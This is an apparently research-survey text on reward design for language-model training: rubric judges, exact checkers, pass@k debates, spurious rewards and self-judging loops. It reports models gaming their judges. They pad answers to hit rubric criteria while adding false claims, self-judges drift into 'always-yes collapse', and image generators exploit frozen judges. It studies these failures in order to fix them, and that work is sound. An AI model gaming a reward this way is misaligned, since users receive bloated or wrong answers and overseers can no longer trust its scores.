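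The prompt's wording may have increased the preference for the base model. The rubric-free judges had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the base model's shorter answers. A neutral prompt, or a comparison by physicians, would give a better estimate of how far quality fell.

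A better training judge reduced the damage. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, overall quality fell less than half as much as with GPT-4o-mini in medicine, and about a fifth as much in science. Even in the best of the four runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the model it started from.

### Why mentioning more pays

In the generated rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% to criteria that penalise errors or other unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than anticipating every way it could be false, misleading or bloated.

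Suppose each extra claim has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion and a 10% chance of being false. On average, ten extra claims then meet one more criterion and add one error. The rubric gives credit for the criterion but usually has no penalty for the error, so the model scores higher by writing more even if its knowledge has not improved.

With training, the medical model's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a stock sentence can often supply, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

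As the model met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answers tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. This suggests that the additional errors came from writing more rather than from each claim becoming less reliable. The evidence is only a correlation, and each setting had a single training run. Training with more weight on errors would show whether the imbalance in the rubrics is the cause.

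### Physicians' rubrics and generated ones

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where generated rubrics can be compared with physicians' rubrics. The trained model was the same in both cases.

| | Generated rubrics | Physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on including something | 90.2% | 76.1% |
| Weight on avoiding errors or unwanted content | 8.6% | 22.5% |
| Trained model preferred with the rubric, among prompts where it was better without | 69 of 77 | 250 of 311 |
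| Trained model preferred with the rubric, among prompts where it was worse without | 304 of 355 | 237 of 407 |
| Discrimination | 0.04 | 0.22 |

"Better" and "worse" here refer to the majority verdict of the judges who used no rubric, and the table leaves out ties. The generated rubrics were almost useless for telling which answers had improved, since they favoured the trained model nearly as often when it had become worse as when it had become better. The physicians' rubrics were more useful, but they still favoured the trained model in more than half the cases where it was worse.

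Both the prompts and the rubrics differ, and overall quality fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench, so the physicians' criteria may not fully explain the difference. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only on generated rubrics. A fairer test would train one model on each kind of rubric, using the same prompts, and have physicians compare the results.

### Two attempted repairs

One repair, from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), randomly leaves out 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step. It leaves out the same criteria for all the answers to that prompt, so their scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns its reward only some of the time.

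The experiments trained Qwen3-8B on generated rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger "gold" judge, was used only to monitor progress. Qwen3-8B was tested on HealthBench-Hard (1,000 difficult medical conversations) and ResearchQA (research questions). The table gives the gold judge's scores.

| Test | Version | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
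| HealthBench-Hard | No dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | No dropout | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | 50% dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout kept the later scores higher but did not stop the decline. On both tests, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than training to the end with dropout. Finding that peak requires a better judge than the one that supplies the reward, and the gold judge cost at least 20 times as much per token.

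It is also unclear why dropout helps. Mathematically, each criterion still pushes the model in the same direction on average, and dropout only makes the push noisier when it depends on a single criterion. The paper therefore offers the idea of an unreliable shortcut as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

Randomly dropping criteria can be less effective when some are similar. If two criteria require nearly the same thing, dropping each with a 50% chance removes both only a quarter of the time. Dropping them together as one block removes both half the time, and this version improved the gold score further.

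*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to repair the rubric before training starts. One copy of a language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. For example, an answer to "What is the capital of France?" could name Paris but place it in Asia. A second copy confirms that the flaw matters, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and a fourth checks the revision. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

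The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers for which benchmarks already specified the better one. GPT-4.1-mini scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time using rubrics that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote in a single attempt, 74.0% using rubrics from the best rival method, and 77.1% using the repaired rubrics. The figure was only 72.8% when the rubrics were repaired using answers that were not written to exploit them, so the attacks accounted for much of the gain. In training, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models.

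This approach addresses omissions more directly than dropout, which leaves the text of the rubric unchanged. But the same language model both looks for the flaws and confirms them. If it wrongly treats two names for one drug as different drugs, it won't flag advice to take both.

### Which parts come from outside

The word "gold" makes the stronger judges sound more authoritative than they are. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their gold judge is not ground truth. They argue that a fixed bias could not explain why its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, but its errors may change as the model's answers change. It also scores answers against a rubric, so it may miss faults that the rubric omits. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three-model panel with medical experts, the panel's unanimous verdict had an average F1 score of 80.5, which leaves considerable room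 for errors that all three models share.

In the sore-throat example, a physician's rubric could require two warning signs, but the judge would still decide whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" counts as one of them. If a language model writes the rubric without reliable references, even the criteria come only from what language models have already learned. If the model in training also applies the rubric, as in Yuan and colleagues' five-point scheme, its own weights determine every verdict.

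Expert verdicts on a sample of answers can expose a judge's errors, and statistical methods can use that sample to correct its other scores. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of expert labels an evaluation needs by more than half.

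## Whether checked training reaches beyond the base model

Even a perfect checker can only pick out right answers from those the model writes. A higher score after checked training may mean that the model can solve new problems, or only that it succeeds more often on problems it could already solve. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) describes a small experiment designed to distinguish these two possibilities.

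### Training on exactly checked programs

Qwen3-4B wrote programs in a simple language for editing text. Each task gave it two examples of what the program should do, and the program also had to work on hidden examples. Suppose the visible examples map "Mary Shelley" to "SHELLEY" and "Alan Turing" to "TURING". A program that drops the first five characters and capitalises the rest fits both, but it turns "Ada Lovelace" into "OVELACE".

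An interpreter ran each program and compared its output with the correct output character by character, without using a larger model. In each of two rounds, the model attempted new tasks, and Strozzi fine-tuned it on the programs it wrote that also worked on the hidden examples. The table shows the share of 200 test tasks solved in at least one attempt.

| Test programs | Attempts per task | Before training | After two rounds |
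|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three components | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Up to three components | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Up to four components | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Up to four components | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The trained model scored higher than the base model with 8 attempts but lower with 64. On the easier set, raising the number of attempts from 8 to 64 added 22 points to the base model's score but only 8.5 to the trained model's.

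In all four training runs that Strozzi compared, the base model solved more of the 200 tasks at 64 attempts than the trained model did, by 6 to 15 tasks. The average gain at eight attempts also shrank from one round to the next, from 7.2 points to 1.9 on the easier set and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder one.

The experiment covers one model, one language and two rounds, and all four runs used the same test examples. The "base" had already trained on programs of up to three components, so some learning happened before the measurements began. More rounds might have changed the result, especially on the harder set, where scores were still rising.

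### Why the curves cross

A made-up case with two tasks shows how training can improve a model's results with eight attempts per task but worsen them with 64. Before training, the model solves task A in 10% of attempts and task B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 60% and B in 0.2%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the success rate per attempt.

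| | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, task A | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| Base model, task B | 2% | 15% | 73% |
| **Base model, average** | 6% | 36% | 86% |
| Trained model, task A | 60% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Trained model, task B | 0.2% | 1.6% | 12% |
| **Trained model, average** | 30% | 51% | 56% |

Checked training can produce this pattern even when every verdict is correct. With eight attempts per task, the base model solves tasks like A 57% of the time and tasks like B 15% of the time. Most of the programs it then trains on come from tasks like A, so it may drift away from the unusual approaches that tasks like B require.

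Majority-vote training moves probability towards the most common answer, whether or not it is right. Strozzi's loop moved probability only towards correct programs, but the model already wrote those programs.

If training never lowered the success rate on any task, the trained model's pass@k curve could not fall below the base model's. A crossing larger than the sampling noise therefore means that the model got worse at some tasks. Other tasks may still have become newly solvable, because pass@k is an average over tasks and a larger number of losses can outweigh a few new successes. Only a task-by-task comparison can show whether any did.

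### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had already found such crossings on a much larger scale. They compared base models with versions trained against true answers or program tests in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved a share of problems about nine percentage points higher than its trained version did at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

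Yue and colleagues also compared the models problem by problem. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that test covered only two problems.

By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above the base model no matter how many attempts each had. A teacher's solutions can contain steps that the student would almost never write, whereas a checker's verdict only selects among the student's own attempts.

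Absolute Zero, which writes its own coding tasks and has Python check the answers, fits the pattern less clearly. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested its 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions on coding problems and AIME. Training helped at small *k*. The base models were ahead at large *k*, but not by a statistically significant margin. Chae and colleagues suggest that the changing supply of tasks helps preserve the model's range.

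They still conclude that the base model limits what Absolute Zero can do, and offer a proof that training can't give probability to solutions that have zero probability under the base model. Like Rad and colleagues' similar result, the proof matters little in practice, because real probabilities are rarely exactly zero. The experiment shows neither a clear gain nor a clear loss in reach.

*ProRL* (2025), whose results Strozzi summarises, is the main evidence that checked training can reach beyond the base model. It trained a model for thousands of steps on varied tasks. A penalty kept the model close to a reference version, which was reset from time to time so that the model could move far from its starting point in stages. Pass@k rose at every *k*, and the trained model solved problems that the base model had failed in every attempt. It also solved graph-colouring puzzles of sizes not in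 its training.

Strozzi's two short rounds do not test that method, which gave the model much more time and variety. Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training could surpass the base model.

### Reliable steps and longer solutions

One way for checked training to produce new solutions is to make familiar steps more reliable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, start from a simple calculation. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability

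0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

or about once in 400 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, or one attempt in six. No step is new, but a problem that looked impossible is now within easy range.

To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four systems of symbols, each with its own combination rules. In one, each state is three letters, and combining two states adds the letters' positions in the alphabet, starting from A = 0 and wrapping round after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 single-operation problems, rewarding exact answers, then tested them on problems that needed two to five operations.

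Before training, the models failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on the problems they solved this often was about 60%. Success rates on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

This is a real gain on problems the checker never marked, and it supports Song and colleagues' suggestion that mastering simpler tasks could help with harder ones. But Wang and colleagues accept that the new abilities reduce to mastery of the individual steps, so Yue and colleagues could reasonably call the same result better use of existing skills. They disagree partly about whether a long solution counts as new if the model could already do each step.

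The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well, while Qwen models lost much less. The average reward can therefore rise even as some of the skills that contribute to it get worse.

### The few decisions that training changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where the gain arises within individual solutions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with true answers, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then sampled new solutions mostly from the base model, using the trained model's most probable next token only where it differed from the base model's.

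The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy reached 18.4%, about 90% of the full gain. Part of this came from the opening word, since making the base model begin every solution with "Alright", as the trained model does, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%. The later choices mattered more, and simple rules could not reproduce them. A rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy to 4.5%.

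Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that favours whole solutions to which the base model already gives high probability, which is close to pure sharpening with no outside signal. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the model trained on true answers, and gave no consistent gain on AIME. Training on true answers evidently did more than raise the probability of solutions that were already likely under the base model.

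With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly missed significance. The combination also runs two models at every token, so the same number of attempts does not take the same amount of computation. Even so, the trained model's choices appear useful beyond the problems it can solve alone. Losing rare solutions may be a side effect of this kind of training rather than a requirement for higher accuracy.

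### How far pass@k can be trusted

All these comparisons count successes over many attempts, and some successes are lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would get 23% of problems right at least once in 256 attempts, and 64% in 1,024 attempts. Real models don't guess uniformly, but the calculation shows how much checking only final answers can overstate a model's ability when the number of attempts, *k*, is large.

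Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and four of six for the trained model. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the crossing, although the AIME sample is tiny. They are also an unlikely explanation for the coding results, since it is hard to guess a program that passes a full set of tests.

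A weak check can inflate pass@k in coding too. In Strozzi's experiment, the base model had 64 attempts at each task. It wrote at least one program that fitted the two visible examples for 79.0% of the easier tasks, but it wrote one that also passed the hidden examples for 68.0%. Counting every program that fitted the visible examples as correct would have overstated its pass@64 on these tasks by 11 percentage points.

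A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row may still be able to solve it. By the usual 95% bound, its true success rate could be as high as about 3/128, or 2.3%. At a success rate of 0.24%, as in Wang and colleagues' example, a model has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Their 22.6% figure is therefore good evidence that problems became reliably solvable, but weak evidence that the base model could never solve them.

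Strozzi raises a similar objection to ProRL, having found that some kinds of task appeared unsolvable only because the sample contained very few of them. But those groups had at most five tasks, with eight attempts each. The finding is a reason to check success rates of zero, but it doesn't show that the ones in ProRL were wrong.

Even a true success may be of little use if it comes once in 1,000 attempts. A person who asks for medical advice can't read 1,000 answers to find the good one. If an exact checker is available when the model is in use, as with a formal proof, rare successes are valuable, and it is a real loss if training reduces the number of problems the model can solve in many attempts. Without such a checker, raising the success rate on a problem from 2% to 60% is an important gain, even if the base model could already solve it occasionally.

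A learned judge can close part of this gap. Strozzi trained a copy of the model on the interpreter's results to predict which programs would work beyond the visible examples. In one test with eight attempts per task, this judge picked a working program for 42.5% of the tasks, compared with 33.5% for taking a program that fitted the visible examples. Perfect selection would have reached 44.0%. Like training, the judge made existing solutions easier to use but added no new ones.

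### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A more basic problem is that the checker may contribute little to a rising score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no correct information and tested it on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |
| Random | 21.4 |
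| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Agreement with the majority vote | 27.1 |
| Agreement with the true answer | 29.1 |

Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each produced most of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Neither should teach a model to answer correctly, because a random reward has zero discrimination and a reward for wrong answers has negative discrimination. Rewarding correct answers added only 7.7 points more than the random reward did, about a quarter of its total gain.

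The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which come from other developers. The result therefore reflects Qwen as much as the training. This also affects how to interpret much of the evidence on majority voting and self-play, because many of those experiments used Qwen2.5 models and the same mathematics benchmarks.

### Competing explanations

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

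Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. True rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. This is strong evidence that the checker's information matters when the model can't recall the answer from memory. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the role of memory inside the network and hypothesizes that uninformative rewards switch Qwen from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

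Part of the gain on MATH-500 was also due to the prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that the base model did much worse when its prompt used a chat format it had not been trained on, so much of the apparent improvement was a recovery of the accuracy it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with official or standardised results. They argue that training should at least beat a base model with ordinary worked examples in its prompt.

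The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* instead points to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can raise a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours behaviours the model already has, even when rewards are random. Qwen, for example, often writes Python code in its reasoning without running it. The share of solutions containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%, and in Qwen these solutions tend to be more accurate.

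Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive limits on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that it is too weak to be a useful signal. They find that clipping does make the model's output less varied, but that this alone does not guarantee better answers. They also report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, which can't be explained by Qwen models having memorised the benchmarks. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle.

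These cases may all start from a model that can already do the task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, which suggests that the prompt called up a skill that random updates could then strengthen. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. They note that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models.

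### The control an outside signal needs

Attributing a gain to an outside signal requires a second run with the same base model, problems, algorithm and number of steps, but without the signal's information. The simplest way to remove that information is to shuffle the checker's verdicts among the answers to each problem. In the 17 × 24 example, three of the eight solutions would still earn a reward, but they would be chosen at random. The untrained model also needs a prompt that lets it perform as well as it can.

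The test should also include a second model family and problems written after the models' training data ends. To claim that checked training reaches beyond the base model, a study must also sample many attempts from the base and trained models, record which problems each one solves, and check that the solutions are sound.

Two of the coding experiments with noisy rewards came close to running this control, with very different results. Uninformative test verdicts produced less than a tenth of the gain from perfect verdicts in Rad and colleagues' experiment, but about 70% of that gain in Plesner and colleagues' experiment.

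## Hybrid loops that keep the judge tied to outside evidence

Checking every answer against an outside source can be slow or expensive, and many tasks have no complete check. Some designs therefore rely mainly on a learned judge and use outside evidence to correct it. How much evidence they need depends partly on whether the judge sets the reward or only advises the model that writes the answers.

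### Learning to find flaws with the solution in view

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use the judge to guide revision. A generator writes a solution, and a verifier accepts it or rejects it with comments. The generator revises rejected solutions until the verifier accepts one or the rounds run out. With an untrained Qwen3-8B in both roles, the verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated.

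A verifier can learn from an answer key that a solution is wrong, but not where the error is. Wu and Raghunathan noticed that a model can often find the error when it sees a reference solution, because it then only has to compare the two solutions. The commit-first rule also turns judging into a comparison, but it needs a judge that can solve the problem itself.

Training starts with the generator's attempts at a set of problems. A "student" verifier sees only the problem and the attempt, and writes a verdict with comments. The "teacher" is the same model with the reference solution added to its prompt. At each token of the student's text, the program compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to the possible next tokens, and adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student also earns a reward when its verdict agrees with the answer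 key. The combined loss is

L = L_OPD + λ × L_RL

where L_OPD is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, L_RL is the loss for wrong verdicts, and λ sets the balance between them. The finished verifier works without reference solutions. The second term has a parallel in *Critique-RL* (2025), where a critic trained to give helpful comments also had to maintain its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

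Training the student on its own text mattered. Fine-tuning it on comments written by the teacher brought no gain. Adding a reward from a second model that graded the comments, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, had little effect, though this test used GPT-5.2 instead of DeepSeek's expert-trained grader.

One test problem concerned a sequence that starts with the numbers 1 to 2020, after which each term is the average of the previous 2020. The generator's solution treated the limit as the plain average of the starting numbers and gave 1010, but the correct answer is 1347. The untrained verifier accepted this solution, while the trained one rejected it and correctly identified the error. The trained verifier's comments are not always this accurate. On a problem about a slow watch, it correctly rejected the answer but criticised an elapsed time of 140 hours, then calculated the same figure itself.

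The largest gains came on SciKnowEval, a set of science questions. On the questions that Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 of its initial attempts, accuracy was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. On questions it had solved less than 20% of the time, the trained verifier raised accuracy from 11.5% to 42.4%. Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times as large, reached 8.0% and 23.6% on these two groups. However, it answered only once, while the smaller model could revise its answer over many rounds.

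The gains in mathematics were smaller. On the easier half of the problems, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. To isolate the effect of the comments, Wu and Raghunathan took the verdicts from the answer key. Comments from the untrained model then added 5.2 percentage points compared with only saying that the solution seemed wrong, and comments from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

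### Improvement after ordinary training had levelled off

Wu and Raghunathan next trained the generator inside this loop. They started from a Qwen3-8B model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning on true answers. In each training episode, the generator wrote a solution and revised it using comments from the trained verifier, whose weights stayed fixed. The reward depended only on whether the final revision matched the true answer.

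The generator also became better at solving problems in one attempt without a verifier. Its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain. A likely reason is that comments helped the generator solve some problems on which all its unaided attempts failed, and training could then reward those successes.

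The ablation shows how much of this depended on the reference solutions. The figures average the two groups of problems.

| Training | Accuracy in one attempt | Accuracy after 20 rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, levelled off | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Then given the first half of reference solutions | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Then trained in the loop, with the model checking itself | 29.8% | 39.4% |
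| Then trained in the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Even without reference solutions, the loop produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained in single attempts. The trained verifier helped more when the model could revise, adding almost four points.

The run in which the model checks itself is still externally grounded, because the true answer determines the reward. It can therefore work with a mediocre judge, since a bad comment may waste a revision but can't earn a reward for a wrong answer. Every run kept the true answers in the generator's reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained verifier could supply that reward on its own.

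Wu and Raghunathan trained the generator for only one iteration and never retrained the verifier on the improved generator's mistakes. They propose repeating the cycle but have not tested it.

### Self-play with a few thousand human examples

R-Few, a self-play system from Yu and colleagues that mixes in human-written examples, still labels its new questions by majority vote. The human examples carry extra weight in the solver's training. They influence what the system practises and supply some correct answers, but they do not correct the votes directly.

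| Share of the human collection | Approximate number of examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| None (R-Zero) | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| 1% (R-Few) | 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| 5% (R-Few) | 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| All (General-Reasoner, a separate system) | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model, using self-play and 5% of the examples, did slightly better than General-Reasoner did with the whole collection. The smaller model remained 3.6 points behind.

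The human examples do not account for all of R-Few's lead over R-Zero. R-Few also ranks questions by how often the solver succeeds and trains on those in the middle of the range. Removing this filter from the 8B version lowers its average to about 55.3, so the filter may explain nearly half of the three-point lead. A run with the filter but no human examples would separate the two effects more clearly.

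When Yu and colleagues drew the examples from a single subject, scores tended to rise most in that subject, and mathematics examples brought the broadest gains. A developer could therefore steer self-play towards a neglected field by choosing examples from it.

### Kimi K2's critic

In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a self-judging method to train Kimi K2, a large commercial model. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report, K2 acts as its own critic and judges its outputs against rubrics. The same training uses K2's attempts at tasks with checkable answers to update the critic.

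According to aakashkumarnain's summary *Kimi K2*, the team first fine-tuned the critic on a mix of public and in-house preference data. The critic then compares pairs of answers using several sets of rubrics, including some written by human annotators. Outside evidence therefore enters through the preference data before reinforcement learning, and through the checkable tasks and the rubrics during it.

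This arrangement assumes that better judgment on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that can't be checked. Training on mathematics and coding may teach a critic to notice contradictions or unsupported steps, but it provides little evidence about whether a report is clear or leaves out something important. K2's critic has to rely on evidence from other tasks when it grades such a report, while a judge that runs code can test the answer it is grading.

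The benchmark scores for K2 measure the finished model, which also depended on its pretraining, synthetic data and training on checkable tasks, so they can't isolate the critic's contribution or show whether it stayed accurate when judging writing. The claim that checkable tasks keep the critic reliable on other tasks is an assertion about the design that was not measured.

### A judge that learns to approve everything

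In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when a model judges itself without such outside evidence. They trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each prompt, and the reward depended on how many the judge answered with "yes".

When the same weights wrote and judged the responses, the reward could rise either because the responses improved or because the judge became more lenient. Dash and colleagues call the second outcome "always-yes collapse". Accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

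The main safeguard is to keep training the model as a judge on a fixed set of responses with known labels. It also trains on recent responses, which it labels by voting repeatedly on each checklist question. Out of eight votes, six or more "yes" votes make a positive example, and three or fewer make a negative one. Questions with four or five "yes" votes get no label. If a response fails the checklist as a whole, a separate penalty makes "yes" less likely on the questions that received at least one "yes" vote.

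Accuracy reached 74.8% with known labels, three votes per question and a strong penalty. It rose to 75.6% with a weaker penalty, to 76.3% with recent responses added, and to 77.0% with eight votes per question. The table compares these results with those from training on other judges' verdicts.

| Source of the verdicts | Training steps | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
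| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| The starting model, used as a fixed judge | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| A program that checks the actual requirements | 200 | 87.2% |

The fixed copy of the starting model caused neither collapse nor improvement. The self-judging run with safeguards improved, but much less than runs with stronger outside judges. It also stopped after 100 steps, while the figure for the unprotected run comes from step 400, so the experiment doesn't show that the safeguards prevent collapse in longer training. Every protected run used known labels, so it is unclear whether the penalty or the recent responses would help without them.

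Splitting the judgment into small questions can make a weak judge more useful. GPT-OSS-20B had a discrimination of 0.14 when it judged whole responses and 0.59 when it judged each requirement separately. After 500 steps, the model trained on GPT-OSS-20B's per-requirement verdicts scored 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for the model trained on its whole-response verdicts. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, training on whole-response verdicts did slightly better, at 85.6% compared with 85.0%.

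### Frozen and shared judges in image generation

Freezing the judge stops it from becoming more lenient, but the model can still learn to exploit it. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, separated these two effects in Scale-RAE, a model that both generates and interprets images. The interpreting part judged whether an image matched its prompt, and that score was the reward. The judge used the weights being trained in five runs and kept its original weights in five others. Training was otherwise the same.

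On GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, the score fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. Most of the drop therefore happened even when the judge did not change. The images still looked coherent and varied, but they departed from the prompt, as in one where a white truck had become a van.

Chen and Pan also tested the judges on 300 fixed pairs of good and bad images. The frozen judge ranked the good image higher 81.2% of the time throughout training, while the shared judge's rate fell to 63.0%. But the frozen judge did not stay as steady on new images. On those the model was currently producing, the correlation between the frozen judge's scores and those of three separate image-scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

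Updating the judge on new images helped only briefly when the judge supplied the labels itself. Over five rounds of 2,000 steps each, Chen and Pan repeatedly updated the judge this way and froze it again. Its agreement with the outside scorers recovered after each update but declined again within every round, and the peak fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth.

A frozen critic may still be useful for a short run. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains a critic to predict whether an idea will improve a machine-learning program, so the system has to test fewer ideas by running them. In one experiment, the frozen critic supplied every reward, without any test results. The model still improved, most clearly on a graph-generation task. But the runs that compared different numbers of critic votes lasted only 40 steps, which gave the model little time to learn the critic's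 weaknesses.

### Scoring one image in sixteen

Chen and Pan's fix lets the judge change for the first 250 steps, then locks it. After that, scores from the three outside scorers replace the judge's scores on a small share of the new images. The full method also has the judge score noisy copies of each image. It uses the outside scorers mostly on images that the model's still-changing judge rates much higher than the locked judge does, and uses the outside scores to correct the scores of other images.

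| Reward | Images scored from outside | GenEval, Scale-RAE | GenEval, Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 49.5 | 73.0 |
| Locked judge only | None | 44.9 | 69.4 |
| Locked judge with outside scores | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 75.5 |
| Full method | 1 in 32 | 57.5 | 77.4 |
| Full method | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 79.2 |
| The three outside scorers only | All | 51.5 | 74.3 |
| A separate vision-language judge only | All | 56.0 | 76.8 |

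Adding outside scores for one image in 16 turned a loss into a gain on both models. Using the same outside scorers for every image gave a worse result, probably because they reward images that people tend to prefer, while GenEval tests only agreement with the prompt. The outside scorers are learned models, and a generator trained only on their scores can learn to raise those scores while following the prompt less closely. The full method's lead over the vision-language judge comes from its other additions as well as the sparse outside scores.

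### Verification when progress stalls

The Chinese company Meituan uses verification as an extra task in training LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, a 560-billion-parameter model. When the model stops improving at generating answers, the training program starts a phase in which the model judges its own recent attempts. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), this phase emphasises difficult cases and ties the influence of verification to the quality of the attempts, to discourage shortcuts.

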